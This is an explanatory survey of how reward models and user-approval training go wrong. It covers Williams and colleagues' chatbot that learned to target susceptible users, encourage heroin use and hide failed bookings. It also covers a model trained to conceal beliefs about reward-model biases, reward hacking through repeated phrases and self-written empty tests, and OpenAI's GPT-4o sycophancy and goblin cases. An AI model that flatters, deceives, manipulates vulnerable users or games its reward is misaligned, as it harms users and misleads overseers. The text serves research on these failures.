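Predicting people's ratings more accurately doesn't help if people rate harmful behaviour highly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a chatbot on its users' approval, such as a thumbs-up. The researchers, mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, built four kinds of situation. They used about 128,000 different opening scenarios so that the chatbot would not see the same one twice.

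| Situation | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Is tempted by a harmful habit, such as drug use or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Wants a booking but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, discourage the booking or ignore the error |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure about doing something harmful, and enjoys it if they do | To play down the risks so that the user goes ahead |
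| Political questions | Reveals a political view through the question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A language model simulated each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot directly on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, so there was no reward model whose prediction errors could explain the results.

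The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already been through safety training. It behaved well at first, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds it was giving seriously harmful advice. It told a chef recovering from heroin addiction to take a small dose before a critic's visit, and it encouraged an organ transplant patient to skip the medicine that prevents rejection. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

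None of this required the chatbot to look far ahead, because conversations lasted one or two replies. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbot did not become noticeably more harmful.

#### How the chatbot singled out susceptible users

In the first experiments every user rewarded harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible and gave the chatbot notes about each user's character. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits while treating the others properly.

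One example uses two versions of a restaurant owner who has been shouting at his staff and his wife. Both send the chatbot the same message, and only the notes about their character differ. When the notes described him as open to feedback about his anger, the chatbot praised him for facing the problem and suggested exploring its causes. When they described him as easily led by the chatbot, it told him to shout more often.

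After training, ratings rose slightly among users who were not susceptible, from 6.8 to 7.1, and more among susceptible users, from 4.3 to 6.5. Because susceptible users made up only 2 per cent of the total, their higher ratings added just 0.04 points to the average, too little for a developer to notice. A chatbot trained only on susceptible users scored 1.4 with the others. Encouraging everyone's worst impulses would therefore have lowered the average rating, so the chatbot could earn higher ratings by telling its users apart.

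The notes about gullible users might have made it too easy for the chatbot to identify susceptible users, so the researchers tried other cues, with half the users susceptible. In one version, the susceptible users liked red and the rest liked blue. The chatbot learned to use this arbitrary difference even faster than it had learned to use gullibility. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to infer a user's group from their next reply, and it made more mistakes. In that version and one where the opening messages differed only subtly, about 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with about 20 per cent of those with other users.

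Like joint speed in Reacher, the red and blue cues were only correlated with what earned approval. Relying on joint speed was an error in the learned reward, but the red and blue cues correctly predicted who would reward bad advice. More ratings of the same kind would therefore only have made the chatbot better at targeting those people.

#### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety datasets made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, the chatbot remained about as harmful in therapy conversations. But it scored better on standard safety tests, so the safeguard made the problem harder to detect.

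Those tests were poor at detecting the harm in any case, because general tests contain few of the cues that set off the behaviour. On two tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and one of toxic language, most of the harmful chatbots scored about the same as before training. When only 2 per cent of users had been susceptible, the difference disappeared.

The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried giving it a plain instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced the harm, but none worked reliably in all four situations. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed the worst conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline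 ones that remained.

In booking assistance, filtering changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking. For example, a user considering a film festival pass asked whether reading subtitles for several films would be tiring. The chatbot replied that it could be and suggested trying some subtitles before committing, without mentioning that the booking system had failed. The filter model's input showed the failure, and its instructions named concealed errors as an example of deception, but many such conversations still passed the filter.

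Several features of the experiment favoured manipulation. The booking tool always failed, users who took a harmful action always enjoyed it, and the researchers had instructed the simulated users in ways that made them susceptible. The results show that training can find and exploit such users, but not how common such users are among real people. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which language models learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. Paid annotators are at least harder to target individually, since a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

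### When training spreads beyond its examples

The chatbot's bad behaviour sometimes carried over to situations it had not been trained on. The version trained to give advice on actions also lied about bookings, and its ratings there rose from 2.9 before training to 7.7, compared with 8.3 for the version trained on bookings. But training on bookings did not make the chatbot more pleasing to susceptible users in therapy conversations.

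A language model can also generalise from beliefs about what reward models prefer. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models' biases and to conceal them, then challenged other researchers to discover what it was trying to do. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The model practised exploiting only some of the biases, and they used the rest to test whether it would exploit those too.

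*Diff Mining* (2026) looked for words that the extra training had made this model more likely to produce. With Spanish text, colour words stood out. This matches one of the held-out biases, that reward models favour Spanish answers containing a colour word. The result is consistent with the model exploiting held-out biases, but a change in word probabilities doesn't show how often it did so in its answers. Similarity between the texts is an unlikely explanation, because chocolate in a recipe has little in common with a colour in a Spanish sentence except that both are meant to please a reward model. The researchers deliberately trained the model to believe that reward models have these biases, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the same objective.

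Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that tested this. The researchers wrote synthetic but realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and mixed a small share of these into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared this model with one that had the same starting point and amount of computing power.

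The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception, reward hacking and health advice. To check that this was not simply because the training conversations resembled the tests, the researchers restricted the conversations to certain subjects. Training only on health conversations improved behaviour on tests unrelated to health. Training on conversations that excluded health and science still improved performance on health tests, which the researchers scored against criteria written by doctors.

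The improvements also persisted through some attempts to undo them. Prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona had less effect on it than on the comparison model, while prompts for helpful health answers worked equally well on both. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice. The model with beneficial training kept much more of its good behaviour outside medicine. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so the researchers can't yet say how much of the protection came from the beneficial traits.

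OpenAI ran the experiment on its own model, and some of the tests were internal, so outside researchers would need to repeat it. OpenAI's result may differ from Williams and colleagues' failed safety training because their chatbot kept receiving approval for harmful replies throughout, while most of the remaining data in OpenAI's experiment was standard training material. The experiment shows that wanted behaviour can spread widely from a few examples, but not that it would last if users kept rewarding the opposite.

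## Tests of reward-model designs

Researchers have designed reward models to limit errors that nobody has noticed yet. These designs change how the model turns feedback into a score, what information it receives, or what kind of feedback it learns from.

### Several reward models instead of one

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that learn from the same feedback but start from different random numbers. They give similar scores to responses like those in the training data. For other responses, the feedback doesn't determine the score, so the models tend to disagree. A designer can treat this disagreement as a warning that the scores may be unreliable.

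Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. For the task of answering as a helpful assistant, the largest reward models ranked held-out answers as people had 69.2 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points. But two models from different pretraining runs, given the same 16 new answers, usually scored different ones highest. On a summarising task, training a policy against one reward model made the reward models disagree more.

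A designer then needs a rule for combining the scores. The table applies four rules to invented scores.

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Off-topic answer that one model overrates | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Padded answer that all five overrate | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.94 |

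The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the sound one because one large error can outweigh four accurate scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) therefore recommends taking the lowest score or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lowest score worse than the other three rules, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers it because it is simpler and better at limiting errors caused by a lack of data.

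Combining scores also requires the models to share a zero point, but the zero points of models trained on comparisons may differ from prompt to prompt. If one model scores every answer to a certain prompt 3 points lower than the others do, taking the minimum always selects that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

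In tests, ensembles of five reward models produced better policies than single models did, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But no rule in the table rejects the padded answer, and real policies exploited errors of that kind. Summarising models wrote too little when rewarded for factual accuracy and too much when rewarded for quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

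The simplified spinning robot from the previous section shows how models come to share an error. Its training data require only that the weights on performance and joint speed add up to 1, and each model's starting weights determine how it divides that total. Suppose five models weight speed at 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. They all predict a reward of 1 for a perfect performance, but they predict rewards from 2 to 8 for a robot that only spins, at a speed of 10. Despite this disagreement, the spinning robot's minimum score is 2 and its mean minus standard deviation is 2.9, so every rule in the table still ranks it first. Taking the minimum would help only if at least one model gave speed a weight below 0.1.

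Pretraining each model separately makes the models more varied, but it takes a lot of computation. Other ensembles need less because their members share one language model and differ only in the final scoring layer or in a small set of extra weights known as LoRA. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective than separate scoring layers. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even LoRA ensembles need extra memory and computing time. Ensembles that share a language model also lose the variety that made separate pretraining useful.

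### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

No example in the robot's training data had a joint speed near 10, so a designer could have lowered the predicted reward simply because the behaviour was unfamiliar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply this form of pessimism to best-of-n sampling. They adapt a technique that encourages agents to explore by giving them a bonus when a small network makes poor predictions, which suggests that the situation is new. Their method replaces the bonus with a penalty.

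They first have the language model answer the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small predictor network then learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features for these answers. This requires no labels, because the reward model itself supplies the targets. For a new answer y to a prompt x, the adjusted score is

r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

Here r is the reward model's score, T is the list of its internal features, and P is the predictor's estimate of those features. The predictor makes larger errors on answers unlike its training examples, so those answers lose more points. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

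Yu and colleagues tested a language model with 3 billion parameters on problems with known answers and increased n to 512. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy at the best n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
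| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly not mathematics) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, generating more answers eventually lowered accuracy on all three sets. The penalty removed most of this decline on GSM8K. The paper describes GSM8K accuracy as rising steadily with the number of answers, but its figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the other two sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model. The reward model was so unreliable on BIG-Bench Hard that including its score halved the final accuracy.

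The researchers' examples suggest that some of the gain from the penalty may come from choosing answers in the required format, which would matter less in a conversation. For one question, the reward model ranked a long, step-by-step answer first out of 1,000, although it was wrong and didn't end in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first.

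The predictor works only if it is neither too weak nor too accurate. When it was trained to reproduce the features of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's, final accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9 per cent. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more closely but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger predictors also reproducing the features of unusual answers.

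However, the penalty for unfamiliar answers lowers the scores of original solutions as well as strange mistakes. It is also very small for mistakes that the language model makes often, because the model's own answers define what is familiar.

### Patterns that a single reply doesn't reveal

Some faults are visible only across many replies. A counsellor may reasonably begin some replies with "Okay", but not most of them. A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot represent this difference. If "Okay" adds 0.1 to a reply's score, it adds as much to the thousandth reply as to the first. A policy trained to maximise the average score therefore raises that average by using the word every time.

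Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed this in two tasks. In the first, a language model wrote a counsellor's next reply in a conversation, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements. In the second, the language model wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from people's choices between stories. After the counselling model was trained using only the reward model, about 60 per cent of its replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. Nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

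The researchers, most of them at the company Sword Health, developed a method called Dynalize to catch such patterns during training. In each training step, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts. Every five steps, a large language model reads a sample of 32 responses, two for each of 16 prompts. Labels tell it which ones scored above the average for their prompt and so which ones training is reinforcing. It looks for faults among these and may write one new penalty, for which it must find evidence under at least two prompts. A smaller language model then checks every new response against the current list of penalties, and the policy trains on

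reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Dynalize drops a penalty once it no longer applies to any of the sampled responses. In counselling, it found 20 penalties in 200 steps, including one for asking several questions at once and another for explaining the science behind an exercise without being asked.

The researchers measured quality with outside benchmarks in which a language model scores the results. The counselling benchmark runs conversations with simulated patients and scores them from 1 to 6. The writing benchmark scores stories from 0 to 100.

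| Task and training | Best score during training | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the policy trained with penalties ended with a higher score than the policy trained without them ever reached, so stopping the ordinary training early would not have matched it. The quality of the policy trained with penalties still declined a little after its peak.

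In one test conversation, a client said he met his wife after her dentist's appointment and they had delicious ice cream. The policy trained without penalties praised how he had framed the story, asked what she had been like "on that first date", and offered to talk about his family or something else instead. The policy trained with penalties asked whether they had gone to a special place or just been spontaneous.

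The patterns also spread to the reasoning that the policy produces before writing a story, even though the reward model never scored that reasoning. Without penalties, the share of this reasoning that named the internet forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

#### Showing the reward model earlier replies

A reward model might penalise repetition if its input included the policy's earlier replies. To test this, Baldo and colleagues had the policy write up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far, and they trained the policy on the average score. With an average instead of a sum, the policy could not increase its reward just by prolonging the conversation.

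The extra history didn't prevent the problem. With the reward model alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the predicted reward kept climbing. The penalties Dynalize discovered partly matched those from the first experiment, including the one for asking several questions at once. The extra history probably wasn't enough because a reward model also has to learn from its training comparisons that repetition is bad, and these may contain few conversations in which the counsellor repeats itself. History from one conversation also can't reveal a pattern that runs across separate ones, such as a galaxy in every story.

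Dynalize only partly overcomes this limit. The model that writes the penalties reads many responses together, but the model that applies them checks each response or conversation separately. A penalty for opening with "Okay" therefore applies even where the word is harmless. The method also cannot penalise a fault until it has appeared in several responses.

#### Teaching the reward model the discovered faults

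Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model. They added about 15,000 new comparisons to the original 30,000, each pairing a high-scoring reply that had none of the discovered faults with a reply that had at least one. A policy trained on the new reward model still exploited it, mostly through different faults. The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, and did not reveal either the old faults or the new ones.

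All these quality scores come from language models. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so its biases could have favoured Dynalize. When two other language models re-scored the counselling conversations, Dynalize's advantages were at least as large. No psychologists or real clients judged the trained counsellor.

### Learning from written reasons

A person's choice between two answers doesn't show why they made it. Some newer reward models write a critique of both answers before picking one. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning and reward them when their pick matches the person's. With only two options, a model can often pick the right answer for the wrong reason.

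Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A person preferred the first because the second contained historical errors. The reward model also picked the first, but wrote that both were correct and that the first was better organised. To see how common such flawed critiques are, the researchers used a language model to compare the models' critiques with ones people had written. Critiques were flawed for 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks and 44 per cent of those made by a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters.

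The researchers, from the Chinese company Alibaba, therefore gave the reward model an extra reward when its critique made the same main points as the person's. It had to pick the right answer to earn this bonus. Measuring the match proved difficult. They first used *recall*, the share of the person's points that the critique covers, and the reward model learned to write far too many points. They then used the F1 score, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of the critique's own points that match the person's:

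F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a person makes two points and a critique covers both but adds eight others, the critique has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 20 per cent, giving an F1 score of 33 per cent. It would not earn the bonus, which required more than 50 per cent.

Late in long training runs, however, the reward model began to write the same critique over and over. Its reward for critiques rose while its reward for picking the right answer fell. Repetition can raise the reward for critiques if the grader counts every copy. Suppose a critique makes one point that covers half of what the person wrote, and one wrong point. Its F1 score is 50 per cent, just short of the bonus. Stating the matching point nine times raises its precision to 90 per cent and its F1 score to 64 per cent. Wang and colleagues then instructed the grader, another language model, to check for repeated arguments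 first.

People rarely write critiques, because writing one takes much longer than picking an answer. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict the bonus for comparisons without a human critique. Like the frozen reward models described earlier, this model became less accurate as the critiques changed during training, unless the researchers kept updating it.

The bonus improved the 7-billion-parameter reward model on all seven benchmarks and raised its average accuracy from 61.6 to 63.4 per cent. (The paper reports 64.8 per cent, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4.) The researchers also trained a policy with each version of the reward model. On average, four language-model judges preferred answers from the policy trained with critiques in 52 per cent of comparisons and answers from the other policy in 39 per cent.

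These gains depend on the grader. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques as right or wrong, and the grader agreed with their labels on 42. A written reason can show a reward model which feature mattered, but the model then trains on a measure of agreement that it can also exploit.

### Inferring what the person was trying to do

A robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush should also pack modelling clay if the person was gathering art supplies, but not if she was gathering only painting supplies. A fixed measure of similarity between objects can't give the right answer in both cases.

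Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, address this with a language model, GPT-4o. It compares the movements a person preferred with others in the same scene and writes down a likely intent, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets new objects, GPT-4o matches each one to a training object that plays the same role under that intent, or marks it as irrelevant. The robot then applies its existing reward function as if the clay were a paintbrush:

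R̃(new situation) = R(matching training situation)

The reward function itself doesn't change. GIFT in effect replaces the overlap between two objects' features with a yes-or-no decision based on the intent.

In simulation, Amin and colleagues compared methods on four tasks involving more than 50 objects in total. They measured how often each method predicted which of two movements a person would prefer, using preferences generated from a known reward. GIFT beat the next best method by 20 per cent in the two packing and storing tasks and by 7 per cent in the two simpler ones. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking GPT-4o without giving it an intent. Matching by appearance confused a broomstick with a paintbrush, and matching by wording confused a toothbrush with a paintbrush. Choosing the best similarity threshold using the test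 answers did not solve this, because a threshold that excluded the toothbrush could also exclude the clay.

On a physical robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured packing the clay, and putting away a phone when the task was to store valuables. The researchers chose the intents against which they judged these results, so the test doesn't show how well the method would infer an ordinary user's wishes.

A wrong intent could make the errors worse. If GPT-4o inferred that the person wanted to pack anything with bristles, the toothbrush would receive the paintbrush's full reward, while a model with shared features might have given it only part of that reward. Amin and colleagues report that the inferred intents can vary unpredictably in how general they are, and GIFT has no way to generalise more cautiously when the intent is uncertain. They also gave GIFT the names of all the objects, whereas a robot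 in a home would first have to recognise them.

### Matching the design to the error

Which design helps depends on why the reward model generalises wrongly. The table also shows how much of each main test involved people.

| Design | Error it addresses | Source of the feedback | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Missing data, if the models' guesses differ | People | A larger reward model and a language model |
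| Penalty for unfamiliar answers (Yu and colleagues) | Missing data, if bad answers look unusual | An existing reward model | Known correct answers |
| Evolving penalties (Baldo and colleagues) | Misleading features, and patterns hidden by missing history | People, including psychologists | Language models |
| Written critiques (Wang and colleagues) | Misleading features, and a wrong reading of why a person chose | People | Benchmark labels and language models |
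| GIFT (Amin and colleagues) | Misleading features, and a wrong reading of intent | A known reward, and demonstrations on a physical robot | The known reward, and the researchers' chosen intent |

People supplied feedback in three of these tests but did not judge the finished policy in any of them. This hardly matters for mathematics problems, but it matters more for counselling, where a language-model judge may favour some of the same things as the reward model. The earlier study *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* also used artificial preferences, so its more favourable findings on ensembles rest on even less human evidence. COACH, which addresses the misinterpretation of praise, was tested with a human trainer, but he was one of the researchers.

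A design can also make an unrelated error harder to notice. When every model in an ensemble overrates long answers, their agreement gives a developer a reason to trust the score, and more comparisons of the same kind would make the models agree even more closely. Written critiques are more promising because a person can say that an answer's length did not affect her choice.

A reward model can predict people's approval correctly and still reward harmful behaviour, because people sometimes approve of it. For example, some users rewarded Williams and colleagues' chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits. The models in an ensemble would all score that encouragement highly, and the users' written reasons would probably support it too. Evolving penalties could lower its score, because they add a second judgement of what counts as a fault. But a language model makes that judgement, and it can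 also miss faults, as Williams and colleagues' filters did.

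## Cases from deployed language models

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and within days began to withdraw it because it flattered users too much. A year later, the company explained why its models kept bringing goblins into their metaphors. It traced both problems at least partly to rewards used in training. Its accounts describe systems that millions of people used, but they don't compare the faulty model with one trained without the suspected reward, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

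### Flattery in GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can also favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

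The other changes involved the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher training data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but changes that seem harmless separately can add up. Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal 1 − w, the candid reply leads by 0.4 − w. Three changes that each move 0.15 of the weight to the thumbs signal would pass separate tests, because the candid reply would still lead by 0.25. Together they move 0.45, which puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.05. OpenAI has not published its weights, and a change to memory would act less directly than a change to the weights.

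A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Willison (2025) called that first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI calls the second post an early assessment, and says that memory made the flattery worse in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post includes a test that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from the rest of the update.

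It is also unclear whether a reward model generalised wrongly. During reinforcement learning the language model writes new replies that no user has rated, so OpenAI must have had some way to predict how users would rate them. If users did reward flattery, accurate predictions would have trained the language model to flatter, much as simulated users' ratings did in Williams and colleagues' experiment. If users liked mild encouragement and the reward model extrapolated from it to gushing praise, the reward model would be at fault. OpenAI's remark about agreeable answers favours the first explanation, but deciding between the two would require the ratings and the predicted scores.

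The policy may have generalised too. Praising a poor business plan and encouraging someone's anger are different behaviours, and a model that learned one from the reward might have begun doing the other as well. The reward may instead have favoured both directly. The posts give no reward scores for either kind of reply.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o passed most of its checks before release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Safety evaluations mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might cause, rather than for flattery of ordinary users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its tests before deployment measured it.

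In a small A/B test, where some users received the new version and others the old one, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the same ratings then make the result look like an improvement. A larger test of the same kind would have reduced random error but not this bias.

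Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, so it is among the more credible parts of OpenAI's account.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and then restored the earlier version of GPT-4o. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would change how it collects and uses feedback, weighting users' long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI didn't say in its posts whether it kept the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal in later training.

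Long-term satisfaction also has problems as a reward. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users who had become attached to GPT-4o complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport. A reward based on these users' satisfaction over several months might have favoured whatever had made them attached, whether or not it was good for them.

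Flattery is also hard to measure from outside. In September 2026 some users still complained about it, but five informal tests in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* suggested otherwise. Five tests are too few to show how often a chatbot flatters its daily users.

### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with complaints that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before the launch, so these figures don't show how often users saw them.

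The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found where it was concentrated. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be a playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy reply therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average non-Nerdy reply.

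The concentration could have causes other than a reward, since the prompt invites whimsy and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

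That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. Outputs with goblins may also have been livelier in other ways, and the reward might have favoured the liveliness instead. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the text again would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

OpenAI's account also doesn't show that the reward was based on people's ratings. Before OpenAI published its explanation, commentators quoted in the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* had guessed that a few human raters were fond of goblins. OpenAI says only that it designed the reward to encourage the Nerdy personality. The reward could have come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons, a language model that judged replies against a written description, or both. The case is good evidence that a learned or designed reward can favour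 something its designers didn't intend, but weak evidence about how human approval generalises.

### How the habit left the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit of using creature words spread beyond that prompt, it tracked those words during training with and without it. Their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Replies without the prompt did not receive this reward, so a mistake by the reward model can't directly explain why they changed. More likely, the policy generalised from the replies that did receive it.

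If training changed something that the policy uses in every context, one would expect the word's frequency to rise by the same proportion in each. For example, adding 1.39 to the log-odds of a rare word makes it about four times as frequent. If training did this to "goblin" in every context, a rate of 1 per cent in Nerdy replies would rise to almost 4 per cent, and a rate of 0.01 per cent in other replies would rise to 0.04 per cent. The word would become more common everywhere but remain concentrated in Nerdy replies, as OpenAI observed.

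A different reward or dataset that favoured creatures everywhere could have produced the same pattern. Ruling this out would require a second training run without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI appropriately says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

The case led outside researchers to try a controlled version. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always contained the word "goblin", using one system prompt at a time, and then tested each model under other prompts. When they trained with "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. One model wrote "goblin" in 60.1 per cent of answers under the training prompt and 50.5 per cent under the others. When they trained with a prompt for a playful mentor, the role that the Nerdy prompt also describes, the word appeared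 mostly under the training prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

Their explanation is that a model has a default character that influences its answers under every prompt. If a training prompt produces internal states close to those of the default, training changes the default and the habit spreads to other prompts. Across four behaviours and 15 prompts, habits tended to spread less when the training prompt was further from the default, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

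By that account, a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt should have spread less than OpenAI reports. But Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by example, whereas OpenAI rewarded it. Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model, only under a prompt for a programmer, on problems where it could earn full marks by writing its own empty test. The model cheated in 49.8 per cent of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that forbade cheating, so behaviour rewarded under one prompt can spread as OpenAI describes.

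Earlier training can also make a habit spread further. When the researchers first taught a model to answer under the playful-mentor prompt as it would with no prompt, the goblin gap shrank from 61.9 to 51.3 points, and the gap for cheating on code disappeared. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so it is hard to predict from a test on a fresh model how far a habit will spread.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy, a KL penalty that measures drift only on answers the model writes without a system prompt. In the programming task, cheating fell to at most 0.2 per cent under all four prompts they tried. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2 per cent, compared with 38.0 before training and 45.4 with ordinary reinforcement learning. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7 per cent. Results varied by several points between runs,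 so the ranking of the methods on accuracy is uncertain. Nobody has reported trying the remedy on a model the size of ChatGPT's.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's replies. This doesn't show that the model itself had changed, because Nerdy replies had contained two thirds of the mentions of goblins, and withdrawing the prompt would have removed many of them without any retraining.

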